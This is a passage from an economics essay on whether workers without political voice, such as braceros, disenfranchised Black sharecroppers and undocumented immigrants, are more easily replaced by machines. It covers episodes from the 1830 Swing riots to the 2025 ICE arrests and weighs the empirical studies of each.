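Tomatoes fit the two-method case well. A mechanical harvester that roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers bought one while braceros were available. California used more braceros than any other state, above all for tomatoes, and its growers adopted the machine rapidly as soon as the braceros were gone. Ohio also grew tomatoes but had braceros in only two years, 74 at the peak of one and 64 the next, and its growers made no such sudden switch. Only these two states have a record of the harvester's spread over time, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it.

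Crop output provides a broader check. In the exposed states, output of cotton and tomatoes, for which good machines existed, fell only modestly and briefly, although the tomato harvester was too rough for tomatoes sold fresh. Output of sugar beets, which growers could only partly mechanize, fell further and for longer. No comparable machines were available for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers or citrus, and production of five of these six crops dropped sharply and stayed down.

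So when migrant workers were excluded, farmers turned to machines if suitable ones were for sale and otherwise harvested less. Under Acemoglu's theory, labour scarcity should also lead people to invent new machines, and San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, tested this with patents. He took 16 crops for which the foreign share of seasonal workers in 1964 ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. Using a text search, he found 2,563 harvesting and mowing patents that American inventors filed between 1948 and 1985 and that mentioned at least one of these crops. He assigned each patent to the crop it mentioned first and compared the yearly counts before and after the programme ended.

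Patenting after 1965 was 3.3% higher for each additional percentage point of foreign labour in a crop's workforce before then. The average crop had drawn about four harvesting patents a year. A typical difference in foreign share between two crops in this sample was 16 points, which corresponds to almost three more patents a year for the crop with the higher share. Weighting patents by later citations lowers the increase per percentage point to 2.3%, which suggests that some of the additional inventions were minor.

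The effect on patenting peaked within three or four years. San infers that some inventors already had nearly finished machines and needed only a reason to release them. Patenting for the exposed crops then remained high for at least 15 years, perhaps because the ban San studied was permanent, whereas Danzer and colleagues found a short-lived response in Germany.

Harvesting, which took about half of all the labour on these crops, accounts for the result. The same comparison gives a much smaller effect for cultivating machines and none for machines that work the soil. One would expect this pattern if inventors were trying to save labour, and it is hard to explain by a general boom in research on fruit and vegetables. Sixteen crops is a small sample, though San gets similar results with 26, and also when he predicts each crop's reliance on braceros from its distance from Mexico.

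The new machines did not fully make up for growers' losses. San used farmland values as a measure of owners' profits and found that they fell in the more exposed counties after 1964 and had not recovered by 1982. Under the two-method explanation, land should have kept its value, because each field in the invented valley leaves $6,000 for rent both before and after the pickers go. Since it did not, many growers must have had no machine to switch to, like the lettuce farmer, or have paid heavily to switch.

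San also draws a lesson for AI. If plentiful labour discourages automation, an AI system that puts people out of work makes labour cheaper and so weakens the case for building the next one. This would limit both the growth of AI and the unemployment it causes. The limit is not very comforting, because it works by lowering the pay of displaced workers or those who compete with them.

### Doubts about the wage result

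Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, questioned the finding that wages failed to rise. He argued that the data were too poor for the method to detect an effect reliably and called the conclusion "tentative at best". Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020), in *Comment on Kaestner, "Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms"*, replied that the original article already contained the checks he asked for and that he had not reanalysed the data, which were public. They added that he had no evidence that wages rose.

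Random errors in the counts of braceros could still hide a gain for American workers, because they would make the estimated effect closer to zero than the true effect. But the errors would have to shrink the effect by more than half to hide even the 3% rise, and by around nine-tenths to hide the 12% rise. Hiding the 3% rise is possible, but hiding the 12% rise seems very unlikely, so the study is much better evidence against a large gain than against a small one.

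Kaestner also suggested that undocumented Mexican workers quickly took the braceros' places, which would mean growers never faced a real shortage. The records are evidence against this. Over 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the years just after the programme ended, even though the government had not relaxed enforcement. Undocumented migration grew later, in the 1970s.

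Philip Martin gives a different account of wages in the Wilson Center's *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers*. He writes that the end of the programme led to a sharp jump in farm pay, and cites the table grape contract that the United Farm Workers union won in 1966, which raised the minimum from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour. The two accounts can both be true, because a union can win a 40% raise on some farms while the state's average wage rises at about the national rate. An observer in 1967 noted with surprise that California farm wages had risen at virtually the national rate since the braceros left. If exclusion did help the union, some American workers gained through organizing, which a supply-and-demand model leaves out.

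### Did the machines come first?

All of this assumes that the ban caused the mechanization, but the causation could run the other way. Growers who had just bought harvesters would no longer have needed braceros, and they might have let the programme lapse.

Votes in Congress suggest that growers still wanted migrant workers when the bracero programme ended. Support for the programme collapsed in 1963, but only among representatives of states that did not rely on it. Representatives of the heavily exposed states backed it to the end, and growers and the Mexican government pleaded for its renewal. San's results also show no sign of faster patenting before 1965 for the crops that used the most foreign labour, and the fall in farm values suggests that landowners had good reason to resist the programme's end.

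The braceros had no voice of their own in Congress. The growers who profited from their work kept speaking for them, even though some growers could already have used machines instead. The growers lost to a coalition that spoke for American farm workers.

Cotton is harder to fit into this account. Martin lists the mechanization of cotton and sugar beets among the *causes* of the programme's end in 1964. By his figures, growers employed 275,000 braceros in October 1959, 137,000 of them in Texas, mostly picking cotton. At the 1962 peak there were 106,000, of whom 72,000 were in California. Texas can therefore have had no more than 34,000, so it lost at least 100,000 bracero jobs in three years. The higher wage the government imposed in March 1962 explains part of that drop. Machines probably explain much of the rest, since Grove and Heinicke, in *Better Opportunities or Worse*, find that mechanization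 was one of several important reasons why cotton harvest jobs disappeared between 1949 and 1964.

The votes rule out the simplest version of reverse causation, in which growers who used braceros no longer cared about the programme. But cotton machines elsewhere may have made representatives of other states less willing to defend it. The timing is much clearer for tomatoes, because growers left an available machine largely unused until the workers were gone.

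### When other workers can take the jobs

Growers in 1965 had few other people to hire, but American employers had more choice after the previous major restriction, the immigration quotas of 1921 and 1924. Before the First World War, close to a million Europeans arrived each year. By 1929 the quotas capped immigration from the countries they covered at 150,000 a year, under a formula that favoured Germans and Irish over Italians and Russians. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2023) compares 460 local economies by how many immigrants from the restricted countries had already settled there. Areas with many Italians lost their supply of newcomers, while areas with the same share of immigrants, but many Germans among them, largely kept theirs.

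Urban employers replaced the missing Europeans one for one, with Americans who moved in from elsewhere and with Mexicans and Canadians, whom the quotas did not cover. The total supply of labour in the cities did not change, so employers had no shortage to make up with machines. In the countryside, hardly anyone came to take the vacant jobs, so landowners bought more equipment and moved away from labour-intensive crops. Mining companies, which depended heavily on immigrants and could not buy suitable machines until the 1940s, reduced both their workforce and their capital.

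Abramitzky and colleagues cite Byron Lew and Bruce Cater's study of tractors on the Northern Great Plains as further evidence that the slowdown in immigration hastened mechanization. Conversely, Lafortune, Tessada and Gonzalez found that an inflow of immigrants in the early twentieth century led farmers away from capital-intensive crops.

As after 1964, American-born workers in the places that lost immigrants did no better than those elsewhere. The measure is rough because it predicts each person's income from occupation and other traits, so it misses raises within the same job. It also compares places, so it may miss the gains that some people probably made by moving to the cities for factory work.

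The quotas add a condition to premise 1, which is that employers who lose migrants turn to machines only if they cannot easily find other workers. Those other workers may also lack political voice. Many of the Mexicans hired in the 1920s had no more security than the people they replaced. During the Depression, the authorities sent hundreds of thousands of people of Mexican descent to Mexico, including some American citizens.

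### The arrests of 2025

Exclusion took another form in 2025, when arrests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people inside the United States, rose everywhere but jumped much more suddenly in some places than in others. In *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, Cox and East (2026) sorted 58 areas, most of them whole states, by whether they had such a jump between January and October, then compared employment using a monthly household survey. They treated foreign-born adults with no more than a high-school education as likely undocumented and focused on farming, construction, manufacturing and wholesale trade.

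In the areas where arrests jumped, the share of these immigrants who were working fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 4%, relative to the other areas. Among men, it fell by 4.6 points. These figures cover only people still in the country, so they exclude anyone ICE had removed. Cox and East attribute the fall to fear of meeting ICE at work or on the way there, and calculate that about six other men stopped working for every man arrested. Because arrests also rose in the comparison areas, the national effect was probably larger than these estimates.

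American-born workers did not take the vacant jobs. Cox and East can rule out a rise of more than 0.1 percentage points in their employment rate in these industries, and they found no sign that employers had raised pay to attract them. Employment among American-born men with a high-school education or less fell by 1.3%. This is likely because undocumented and American-born workers do different jobs on the same site, so a builder who cannot find labourers has less work for everyone else. About 40% of the likely undocumented men in construction are labourers, compared with about 20% of less-educated American-born men.

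Brookings, a research institute in Washington, found a similar pattern in payroll figures when it compared 64 metropolitan areas where arrests surged with others where they did not. Six months after the surge began, employment was 0.43% below its expected path, a shortfall of about four jobs for each additional arrest. The institute's best guess is that Americans would have held half of those jobs. Arrests in streets and workplaces did more damage than transfers from jails, which few people see. A study that Brookings cites found that 1.7% of business locations in Minneapolis and Saint Paul closed.

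Lost customers are part of the explanation, and they set 2025 apart from 1964. Braceros came for a season and went home, so, as San notes, their departure was close to a pure loss of labour. Undocumented residents rent flats, buy groceries and eat out. When they stay at home, shops and restaurants lose sales as well as staff, and a restaurant with fewer diners has less reason to buy labour-saving machines.

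Neither study measured purchases of machinery, and their data stop in late 2025, within a year of the first surges, which is too soon to judge whether employers will automate. California's tomato growers had a tested machine on the market and almost three years' warning, from the wage rule of March 1962 to the end of the programme. A roofing firm in 2025 had no such machine or warning, and it could not tell whether the arrests would outlast the administration, which made a ten-year investment risky. Employers can avoid that risk by renting AI services, but these mostly do office work, and the arrests mainly affected manual workers.

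Growers can also hire guest workers again. The H-2A visa is the modern counterpart of the bracero contract, and employers who use it must provide housing and pay at least a wage that the Department of Labor sets for each state. In California, that wage rose from $7.27 an hour in 2000 to $17.51 in 2022, while the ordinary minimum wage rose from $5.75 to $13 (Giannini Foundation, 2024). Under the adoption rule, the government is steadily raising the cost of guest workers towards the point at which a machine pays for itself. Martin estimates that up to half of American farm workers in 2020 were unauthorized and thinks mechanization could speed up again if the government removes them without letting guest workers replace them.

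### The workers who had already gone

The bracero episode is good evidence that growers substitute machines for migrant labour when the labour disappears, but much weaker evidence about whom machines displace. Most California tomato growers bought harvesters after the braceros had gone home, so no bracero lost a tomato job to the machines that spread after 1964. Pickers who had remained in the fields did lose work to the harvester, and lawyers later sued over it on their behalf. Texas braceros may be an exception, since cotton machines spread while they were still employed, but nobody has separated the effect of those machines from that of the 1962 wage rule.

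No one knows how much the braceros themselves lost. The studies of wages, patents and land all use American data, and none tracks the workers after they returned to Mexico. In 1965 the Mexican government began to let American companies open assembly plants along the border, partly to employ former braceros, but according to the Wilson Center the plants mostly hired young women. At least 100,000 former braceros obtained permanent residence in the late 1960s because American employers sponsored them. Even if someone measured what the others lost, those losses would not appear in a count of jobs lost to machines, because a law caused them.

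The episode also does not show whether a grower with citizens and migrants in the same field would dismiss the migrants first, or whether anyone designed a machine to get rid of workers *because* they had no vote. Answering either question requires a case in which workers who could not vote were still doing the job when the machine was introduced.

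## Cotton mechanization among disenfranchised Black workers

Black workers were still in the fields of Southern cotton plantations when the machines arrived. Black men had gained the vote after the Civil War, but by 1900 most Southern states had taken it away in practice through poll taxes, which people had to pay before they could vote, and literacy tests, which local officials could mark as they pleased. Because these workers were citizens, the threat of deportation cannot explain what happened to them. This makes cotton a demanding test of premise 2, which holds that workers without political voice are easier to replace and less likely to receive compensation.

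### How disenfranchisement lowered pay

White planters used their political influence to limit where Black workers could go. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, describe anti-enticement laws, which forbade planters to hire one another's workers, and vagrancy laws, which made it a crime to have neither a job nor a home. Historians disagree about how well these laws worked. Violence also kept workers in place. The law gave Black families little protection from white attackers, so a planter could offer protection as part of a worker's compensation, and landlords competed for tenants partly through their reputations for violence or restraint.

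Hornbeck and Naidu's model turns this into a formula for what a planter had to pay:

w = W − a − m.

W is what the worker could earn in the North, *a* is the yearly value to him of the planter's protection, and *m* is the cost of moving, spread over the years. Suppose W is 600, *a* is 100 and *m* is 50. The planter can keep the worker by paying W − *a* − *m*, or 450. If the courts protected everyone equally, *a* would be zero and the planter would have to pay 550. A machine that costs 500 a year for each worker it replaces would be worth buying at a wage of 550 but not at 450.

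Tractors for planting and cultivating cotton cut the labour required by about 30%. Growers could have bought them well before the 1930s, but hardly any in the South did. Low pay was one reason. Another was that no machine on sale could pick cotton, so a planter who needed a family for the autumn harvest usually contracted with it for the whole year. The family's spring work then cost him nothing extra, so a tractor would only have replaced labour he had already paid for. California growers, who hired pickers for the season, mechanized earlier.

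### The flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps took in 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. The Red Cross let the counties run the camps, which in practice meant the leading planters ran them. Guards made Black refugees work on the levees and beat people who tried to leave. A planter who wanted his workers back could apply to the Red Cross, which issued passes for their return.

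Many families went to Chicago and other northern cities instead. The abuse in the camps had ruined the planters' reputation as protectors, which lowered *a*, and families who had already lost their homes had less to give up by moving, which lowered *m*. Both changes raised the wage a planter had to pay.

Hornbeck and Naidu used difference-in-differences to compare 163 cotton counties in four states by the share of their land that flooded. They compared counties within the same state and controlled for distance from the river, terrain, crop suitability, and earlier differences in population and farming. The table gives their estimates for a county that flooded completely, relative to one that stayed dry.

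| Difference from an unflooded county | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of population | −13% | −15% | −14%* |
| Value of farm machinery | −7%* | +46% | +124% |
| Average farm size | +4%* | +20% | +106% |
| Land value per acre of farmland | −4%* | −10% | −26% |

*Too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Census records that follow individuals from 1920 to 1930 show that Black residents of flooded counties were 17.8 percentage points more likely to leave their state than Black residents of unflooded counties, 24.5% of whom left. White residents of flooded counties were no more likely to leave than those in unflooded counties. The figures for Black residents come from only 1,186 people whom researchers could find in both censuses. Mistaken matches would inflate the migration rates, but should do so equally in both groups of counties.

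White newcomers took many of the vacant places, so the total population hardly changed, but they cost planters more because they did not depend on a planter's protection. Machinery then spread gradually, and the gap between flooded and other counties appeared in the 1930s and widened. If growers had only been replacing equipment lost in the flood, the gap should have opened at once and closed as growers elsewhere renewed theirs. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had no such flood, did not pull ahead of counties further away. The 1940 estimates are more convincing than those for 1970, because by 1970 flooded and other counties could have diverged for many other reasons.

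Land values did not rise after the flood, and later estimates per acre of farmland are lower. Part of that later fall is probably because owners also cleared poorer land for farming. The Delta and Pine Land Company, one of the largest plantations in the country, saw no increase in profits. The land values suggest that planters had understood their own interests. If they had overlooked a better way to farm, the flood would have forced them into it and made their land more valuable. Landowners had benefited financially from cheap labour, and they lost some of that benefit when the workers left.

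### Evictions under the New Deal

Six years after the flood, the federal government gave landowners a reason to get rid of workers who had stayed. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, part of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, paid farmers to take land out of production so that prices would rise. Sharecroppers farmed much of the cotton land for landlords in return for part of the crop. Landlords received most of the government payment but had to pass on a share to their sharecroppers.

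Suppose a landlord receives $100 for leaving a plot idle and owes the sharecropper $10 of it. If he evicts the sharecropper and hires him back by the day at harvest time, he can keep the whole sum. The federal contracts forbade landlords to displace tenants in this way, but the rule had exceptions, and large landowners were over-represented on the county committees that helped run the programme. Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations in the United States, described many of the tenants as "politically and legally impotent" and thought it would have been surprising if landlords had not evicted them.

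In the oral-history interview *John Twist Discusses the Agricultural Adjustment Act and Its Consequences* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1993), Twist attributes the small tenant share to a warning from Southern politicians, who answered to white voters. He says they told Roosevelt that landlords would evict all their croppers if croppers were entitled to half the money. His account is second-hand, but the warning makes economic sense, because with a half share the landlord in the example would gain $50 from an eviction instead of $10. Entitlement to a larger share would have helped croppers only if somebody enforced the ban.

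Myrdal reports that the number of croppers fell by almost a third between 1930 and 1940. The Depression and low cotton prices would have pushed some of them out anyway. *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (Depew, Fishback and Rhode, 2013) tested whether the crop payments had an effect of their own and found that they played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers. The payments also displaced Black managing tenants, who ran their farms more independently.

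The comparison by race is the closest thing here to a direct test of premise 2. Fishback (2018), in *The Newest on the New Deal*, reports that in cotton counties with more crop spending, the numbers of Black and white croppers fell by similar amounts, but the number of Black managing share tenants fell more sharply than the number of white ones. So being white gave croppers little protection from eviction, though it seems to have helped managing share tenants. Race is only a rough proxy for the vote, since poll taxes kept many poor white people from voting too. Discrimination by landlords could also have produced the gap among managing share tenants, regardless of who could vote. The results therefore give the premise some support for managing share tenants and little for croppers.

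Many evicted croppers stayed in farming as day labourers. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, argues that this is why landlords began buying large machines for ploughing and cultivation in the 1930s, before anyone had worked out how to mechanize the harvest. A landlord who could hire pickers by the day in autumn no longer had to support a family all year, so a tractor in spring now saved him money. These landlords could mechanize because workers were plentiful and had nowhere better to go, whereas landowners after the flood had mechanized because workers were scarce.

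The programme also did wider harm. According to Fishback, infant mortality was higher among both Black and white families in Southern counties that received more of the crop money. The government eventually tightened the rules. *An American Dilemma* notes that the government began paying tenants directly and changed their share, which helped those who still had a tenancy.

### Did the cotton picker push workers out?

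International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker in 1948, and within about two decades hand-picking had almost disappeared. In 1954, planter after planter in the Mississippi Delta told researchers that machines had not displaced a single person on his land. But a tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, remembered that from about 1950 the machines took more of the crop each year, until people picked only the ends of the rows.

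If the planters were right, the machines replaced workers who had already left for better jobs. The workers would have gained, and there would be little displacement for premise 2 to explain. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand-picking to higher pay outside farming and 21% to cheaper machines. The historian Donald Holley used a similar method with different data and attributed 60% to higher pay and 40% to cheaper machines.

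Grove and Heinicke, who discuss both estimates, point out that the inflation-adjusted piece rate for picking fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964. If workers had been leaving faster than growers' need for them was shrinking, growers would have had to pay more.

Grove and Heinicke then estimated the supply of pickers and the demand for them in 12 states over those years. The cost of machine picking fell by 4.14% a year. For each 1% drop in that cost, growers' demand for hand-picked cotton fell by about 1.59%, so cheaper machines reduced demand by

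4.14% × 1.59 ≈ 6.6% a year.

Lower wages offset a little of this, so machines alone would have reduced the amount of cotton picked by hand by 5.7% a year. The actual decline was 12.3% a year, so machines account for about 47% of it. In a simpler version of the calculation, their share is 56 to 65%. Higher pay outside farming explains 4% of the decline in the main version and at most 26% in any version.

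The estimates disagree partly because their percentages measure different things. Peterson and Kislev divided the whole decline between outside pay and machines, leaving out all other causes. When Grove and Heinicke set up a similar model, outside pay was again about three times as important as machines, but the two together explained little more than a third of the decline.

Much of the rest came from government policy. From 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964, the federal Soil Bank programme paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton, which reduced their need for workers, as federal payments to landowners had in the 1930s. By 1958 growers had withdrawn an area equal to 29% of the cotton land of 1956. By a cautious estimate, hand-picking fell by about 14% in the Soil Bank years, after allowing for machines and the other causes.

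Grove and Heinicke make a strong case that demand for pickers fell faster than supply, but their evidence that city jobs mattered little is weaker. Pay outside cotton and cotton yields rose together, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and in the simpler calculation better pay elsewhere implausibly appears to increase hand-picking slightly. The share of the decline in hand-picking attributed to machines also drops from 47% to 10% if yields are assumed to affect only the supply of pickers. It seems more sensible to assume they affect growers' demand too, because a heavier crop takes more picking.

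Peterson and Kislev started in 1930, so their period includes the Second World War, when factories drew workers away. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang, 2024) provides newer evidence that workers' departures encouraged mechanization. Yang used a shift-share design, which measured the North's pull on each Southern county by where its earlier migrants had settled and how many newcomers those places later attracted. Counties with a stronger pull between 1940 and 1970 ended up with fewer farm workers and more tractors. But in Yang's model, the economy's adjustment to this migration accounts for only around 7% of the long decline in farming's share of Southern jobs. Many workers probably left before a machine could replace them, especially in the 1940s. In the 1950s, machines and crop programmes seem more likely to have driven people out.

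### How much cheap labour delayed the picker

Grove and Heinicke's cost figures also help show how much low pay slowed adoption of the mechanical cotton picker. The table gives the expected cost of harvesting a pound of cotton, in 1960 cents.

| Region | By hand, 1949 | By machine, 1949 | By hand, 1964 | By machine, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 13.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Mississippi Delta | 11.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
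| Southeast | 10.7 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

In 1949, picking cotton by machine instead of by hand saved a western grower 6.2 cents a pound but cost a southeastern grower an extra 0.4 cents, a gap of 6.6 cents. Cheaper hand-picking in the Southeast accounts for 2.4 cents of the gap, a little over a third. The rest arose because the machines worked better on the large, flat, dry fields of the West. Cheap labour did delay the mechanical picker, but geography probably mattered more.

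Western growers mechanized first even though many of their pickers were braceros, who could not vote either. Workers without a vote cost more to employ in some places than in others, and federal rules on what growers had to provide made braceros the most expensive pickers to employ, although officials often failed to enforce those rules in the early 1950s.

### Why planters opposed federal welfare

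Evicted croppers and displaced pickers got little public help. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) traces this to planters' need for loyal workers. Planters gave workers benefits beyond wages, such as protection and access to credit, and in return workers stayed put and needed less supervision. Federal pensions or relief payments would have given workers security that didn't depend on the planter, so large landowners used their political power to keep such programmes out of the South. Once machines picked the cotton, planters no longer needed this loyalty and had no reason to oppose the programmes. They may even have welcomed federal welfare, because it relieved them of supporting elderly workers.

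The vote is central to this argument. A review of Alston and Ferrie's later book, published by the Independent Institute, a think tank, notes that tenants needed well-connected patrons to protect them from hostile laws, and that these patrons came from the class that made and enforced those laws. Workers who could vote for a different sheriff would have depended less on a planter's favour.

Some of the evidence fits well with the claim that planters kept relief from their workers to secure labor for the harvest. During the 1927 flood, planters withheld Red Cross rations on the grounds that free food would "spoil" Black workers. Surveys from 1933 and 1935, which Fishback summarizes, found that a larger share of Black than white people received relief in Southern cities, but a smaller share did in the rural South. Prejudice among rural officials might also explain the rural gap, even if they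 weren't trying to secure labor.

The national pension system of 1935 is less clear evidence. It left out farm workers, domestic workers and the self-employed, who together made up 65% of Black workers and 45% of native-born white workers. Planters had a motive to exclude farmhands but little reason to exclude a self-employed barber in Ohio. The difficulty of collecting contributions from millions of small farms, households and businesses would explain all three exclusions.

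The second half of the argument, that planters relented once they had machines, is harder to test because so much else changed at the same time. Federal welfare expanded greatly in the mid-1960s, when the civil rights movement was at its height, Black families who had moved to Chicago or Detroit could vote there, and the 1964 election had given Democrats majorities large enough to pass laws over Southern objections. White Southern opinion was also shifting quickly, and the price of mechanical cotton pickers seems unlikely to have caused that shift. Grove and Heinicke cite polls in which the share of white Southerners who objected to integrated schools fell from 60% in 1963 to 16% in 1970.

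Comparing regions within the South would test this better. Planters in the Delta mechanized steadily from 1949, while growers in the Southeast still picked almost all their cotton by hand through the 1950s. If Alston and Ferrie are right, members of Congress from the Delta should have dropped their opposition to welfare several years before those from Georgia or the Carolinas. If the civil rights movement or the 1964 election was decisive, both groups should have dropped it at about the same time. Without that comparison, Alston and Ferrie explain why planters blocked welfare more convincingly than why they stopped.

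### The minimum wage arrives after the machines

Congress left farm workers out of the federal minimum wage it created in 1938. It did not extend the law to large farms until February 1967, at $1 an hour. The adoption rule suggests that this extension would eliminate some jobs.

The law came too late to make much difference to the harvest, because by 1964 machine picking was already cheaper on average than hand picking in all three regions. It could have mattered more for weeding, which growers had done largely with hoes until chemical weedkillers improved in the late 1950s. Farm pay before the harvest in the 12 cotton states averaged 74 cents an hour between 1949 and 1964, at 1960 prices, while the new minimum was worth about 89 cents. It would have raised costs most where wages were lowest, so growers there had the strongest reason to switch to chemicals. But farm jobs had been disappearing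 for years, so a further fall after 1967 would not by itself show that the minimum wage was responsible.

The delay did not make the transition gentler for workers, because southeastern growers could copy a finished system and switched quickly. Western growers had worked out how to mechanize cotton from planting to harvest during the 1950s, helped by a federal research budget that Congress had doubled in 1946. Low pay had delayed the change, but workers without votes or contracts could do little to slow it once it began. Some Delta planters waited for workers to leave instead of dismissing them, but the workers had no way to make them do so.

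None of the money spent on mechanization went to the people it displaced. Proposals to retrain farm workers or help them relocate failed in Washington, although the government later spent decades helping workers who lost their jobs to imports. Some displaced workers moved north, but Grove and Heinicke cite an estimate that the mechanical cotton picker alone caused at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s. Many others probably stayed, and parts of the old cotton belt are still among the poorest rural areas in the country.

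## What political voice changes for workers who face machines

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, when machines were already picking most American cotton. Many Black field workers in the South therefore gained an effective vote only after they had lost their jobs. An earlier vote might have brought them compensation, slowed the spread of the machines, changed which machines the government paid researchers to develop, or made workers more expensive to dismiss. Economists have good evidence on how votes affect public spending, which bears on compensation. The evidence on the other three effects comes mostly from strikes, riots, lawsuits and visa rules, and it rarely separates the effect of the vote from that of other kinds of political voice.

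### Votes and public money

The Act abolished literacy tests in the seven Southern states that still used them. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) used this change to estimate how much voting rights affect the distribution of public money. Because officials had used the tests mainly against Black applicants, abolishing them mattered most in counties with many Black residents. Cascio and Washington tested whether state grants to local governments shifted towards those counties after 1965, and compared the shift with the one in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had also disenfranchised Black citizens but had no literacy tests.

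In the decade and a half after the Voting Rights Act, counties in former literacy-test states gained about 5% more state money per person for every additional 10 percentage points of Black population. Abolishing the tests would have raised grants to a Georgia county that was 50% Black by about 15% relative to one that was 20% Black. The average county gained 12.4%. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) cites a figure of 16.4% from a later version of the study. States had supplied about 37% of local governments' revenue before the Act, so even the lower estimate is 4 to 5% of a local budget.

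Black registration in the literacy-test states rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968, while in the rest of the South it rose from 60% to 71.4%. Equitable Growth (2020) compared places covered by the Act with places outside it and found that overall turnout rose by roughly 6 to 10%. Few Black politicians held state office in these years, so most of the extra money must have come from white politicians who now had a reason to court Black voters. Governor George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, said in 1971 that Alabama belonged to Black and white alike.

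Nearly three-quarters of the grants paid for education, and Black teenagers' school enrolment rose in the same counties. A displaced cotton picker's children might therefore have gone to a better school. Cascio and Washington did not study payments to individuals, so their results do not show whether the vote brought the picker any compensation for the lost job.

Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) examines what happened when Southern states took the vote away. It compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where voting rules differed. Poll taxes and literacy tests each cut turnout by 8 to 22%. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23% in Black schools, with no significant change in white schools. Farmland became 3.5% more valuable per acre, even though the Black population fell by 4%. From these changes, Naidu estimates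 that Black workers together lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income, while landowners gained 12%. This estimates incidence in the sense used earlier, although it depends on a model of the farm economy and the case did not involve machines.

In 1975 Sweden's parliament voted unanimously to let foreigners who had lived in the country for three years vote in municipal elections. These new voters made up less than 0.2% of the electorate in some municipalities and almost 15% in others. *Inclusion and Public Policy* (Vernby, 2013) uses these differences, which a national law created without regard to local politics, to study how the reform affected municipal spending. Municipalities where noncitizens were a significant share of voters increased spending on education and on social and family services by as much as 6%.

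The effect seems to depend on whether the new voters could change who won. *The redistributive effects of enfranchising non-citizens* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Sánchez-Pagés and Solano-García, 2023) identifies 56 municipalities where the share of noncitizen voters was larger than the winning margin at the previous election. In these municipalities, each additional percentage point of foreign voters raised the local income tax by about 0.07 points. In Ale, one of the 56, the left had won by 2.2 percentage points and 6.5% of voters were now foreign, which implies a tax increase of about 0.45 points, compared with a total increase of about 1.1 points in the average municipality. Foreign voters had no detectable effect in the other 220 municipalities. The estimate is less secure because taxes may already have been rising slightly faster before the reform in close-fought municipalities with many foreigners.

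Foreigners in Sweden were also unusually well placed. They were as likely as Swedes to have a job, their median pay was 93% of the native level, and nearly half were Finns. The results were different in Italy, where Romanians gained the municipal vote when Romania joined the European Union in 2007. *Immigrant rights expansion and local integration* (Ferlenga and Kang, 2025) found that municipalities with more Romanians became more likely to elect Romanian-born councillors, especially where the parties expected a close race. But places with more immigrants also moved to the right and spent a larger share of their budgets on public security and a smaller share on social programmes. This pattern was statistically the same for Romanians, who could vote, and for Albanians and Moroccans, who could not, so the vote did not give Romanians enough influence to overcome the reaction of native voters.

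### Riots and strikes

English farm labourers in 1830 could not vote and had almost no legal way to oppose the machines that were replacing hand threshing, which provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. From August 1830, labourers burned barns, broke machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents, which contemporaries called the Swing riots after their mythical leader, Captain Swing.

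Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) compares 9,674 parishes, using farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a known machine and in 26.1% of those with one. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil to predict where machines would spread. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. With this method, the estimated effect of each additional machine was about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Part of the gap arises because the records miss most machines, but 6.5 is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The evidence that machines increased unrest is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

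The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could more easily find other work. Being able to leave (Hirschman's "exit") reduced their need to protest ("voice").

Soldiers suppressed the riots, judges passed 252 death sentences, and the government transported hundreds of people to Australia. An earlier version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. The main text of the published article does not repeat this result, so it is weak evidence that the rioters succeeded. Even if they did delay the machines, they had to risk being transported to do it, a risk that people with political voice do not have to take. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

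American dockworkers have much safer ways to resist. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, the union for ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, struck for three days over pay and automation. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike but declined to, five weeks before an election. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union against port automation. The contract members approved in February 2025 runs until 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and requires employers to agree job protections before installing machines that still need some human control.

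In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union gave employers more freedom to mechanize. In exchange, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings for fully registered dockworkers. The union left out a second tier of workers, known as B-men, who did much of the heaviest work but could not vote in the union and had no claim on the fund.

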